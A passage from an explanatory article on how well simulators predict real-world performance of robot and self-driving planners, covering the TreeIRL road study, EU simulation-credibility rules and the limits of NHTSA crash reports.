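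By contrast, the simulator was almost useless for a four-legged robot trained by reinforcement learning. The correlation between the robot's simulated and real errors in following speed commands was 0.07 over 200 pairs. A learned correction that took the commanded speed into account raised the correlation to 0.62 but reduced the variance by only about 6%, partly because training it used up some of the real data.

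Badithela and colleagues warn that confidence intervals from control variates can be too narrow when there are few samples, while their own method's intervals remain valid. Both methods estimate averages, and Luo and colleagues leave rare, severe outcomes to future work. If a car fails only on ice, but the simulator has no ice and none of the 100 real runs includes any, then both terms of the estimate are zero. A valid upper limit on the failure rate would still be about 3%, the same as from the real runs alone.

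### From simulation to the streets of Las Vegas

*TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared planners in two simulators and then on public roads. The researchers' own planner, also called TreeIRL, was developed at Motional, a self-driving car company. It uses *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which tries out sequences of acceleration commands against the predicted movements of other vehicles and spends most of its time on the promising ones. A network trained on 1,360 hours of expert driving then picks the most human-like of 100 candidates. The planners controlled speed along a fixed lane, so the study did not test lane changes.

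Three other planners were also tested on the road. MCTS on its own follows the best sequence its search finds. DriveIRL makes a similar learned choice, but from candidates generated by a fixed procedure. DriveIRL-Safe adds a filter that removes candidates likely to cause a collision. The takeover counts in the table are calculated from the published distances and rates.

| | DriveIRL | DriveIRL-Safe | MCTS | TreeIRL |
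|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions per run, 7,051 nuPlan scenarios | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Collisions per run, 134 difficult cut-ins | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Front collisions per run, 717 detailed simulations | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Miles driven on public roads | 64.3 | 87.9 | 115.8 | 268.4 |
| Safety takeovers by the driver | 45 | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| Miles per safety takeover | 1.43 | 6.76 | 7.68 | 17.89 |

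The large nuPlan test could not distinguish the four planners. The detailed simulations correctly ranked DriveIRL last but gave little indication of how far behind it would be on the road. They also rated DriveIRL-Safe and TreeIRL as equal, but on the road TreeIRL drove 2.6 times as far between takeovers as DriveIRL-Safe. If takeovers are independent, TreeIRL's advantage over MCTS has a p-value of about 0.03, so it is less certain than the other three planners' advantage over DriveIRL.

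The road tests count takeovers by a safety driver, who steps in before a collision happens, while the simulator counts collisions. When the researchers simulated what would have happened without the takeovers, they found that a substantial number were unnecessary. A planner that feels dangerous can therefore do worse on the road than its simulated collisions suggest. DriveIRL was more comfortable than TreeIRL in simulation but less comfortable on the road, probably because the driver's sudden braking during takeovers counted against it.

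The detailed simulator also barely showed the effect of delay. The researchers tried two programs for turning a plan into commands, one that took 73 milliseconds on average and one that took 15. With MCTS as the planner, the vehicle braked abruptly 0.29 times per simulated run with the slower program and 0.27 times with the faster one. On the road, it braked abruptly every 0.60 miles with the slower program and every 1.49 miles with the faster one. Tomov and colleagues suspect that MCTS kept planning harder braking while the slower program was still processing an earlier plan.

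The study cannot show how imitation learning, reinforcement learning and MPC rank on the road, because the researchers dropped a pure imitation learner, their own version of Gigaflow and the IDM planner after the nuPlan tests. This was a sensible precaution, but it left untested whether these planners' poor results in simulation would carry over to the road.

### Approval rules and crash reports

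Under the European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, manufacturers can use simulated tests as part of the evidence if they show that the simulator is credible for that purpose. They must describe the simulator's assumptions and limits, check the software for errors, compare its results with physical tests and estimate the uncertainty of those results. Approval also involves track and road tests. The rules do not set one minimum correlation for all simulators, so a simulator may be good enough for testing emergency braking on a dry road but unsuitable for testing a camera in fog.

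The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, has required companies since 2021 to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems. The public reports do not include the miles driven, so researchers need mileage data from elsewhere to calculate a crash rate. If the fleet has driven enough miles, they can then compare its crash rate with that of human drivers on similar roads.

Crash reports are a poor basis for comparing methods. A commercial self-driving car combines sensors, learned perception, a planner, safety checks and sometimes remote assistance, and the company changes the software and the service area over time. The crash rate depends on the whole system, and the reports do not show whether imitation, reinforcement learning or optimisation produced the decision before a crash. Crash reports are more useful for finding gaps in a simulator. A developer can reconstruct a reported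 crash and run the same software in the simulated scene. If the simulated car avoids the crash every time, the reconstruction may be wrong, or the simulator may lack whatever caused the real crash.
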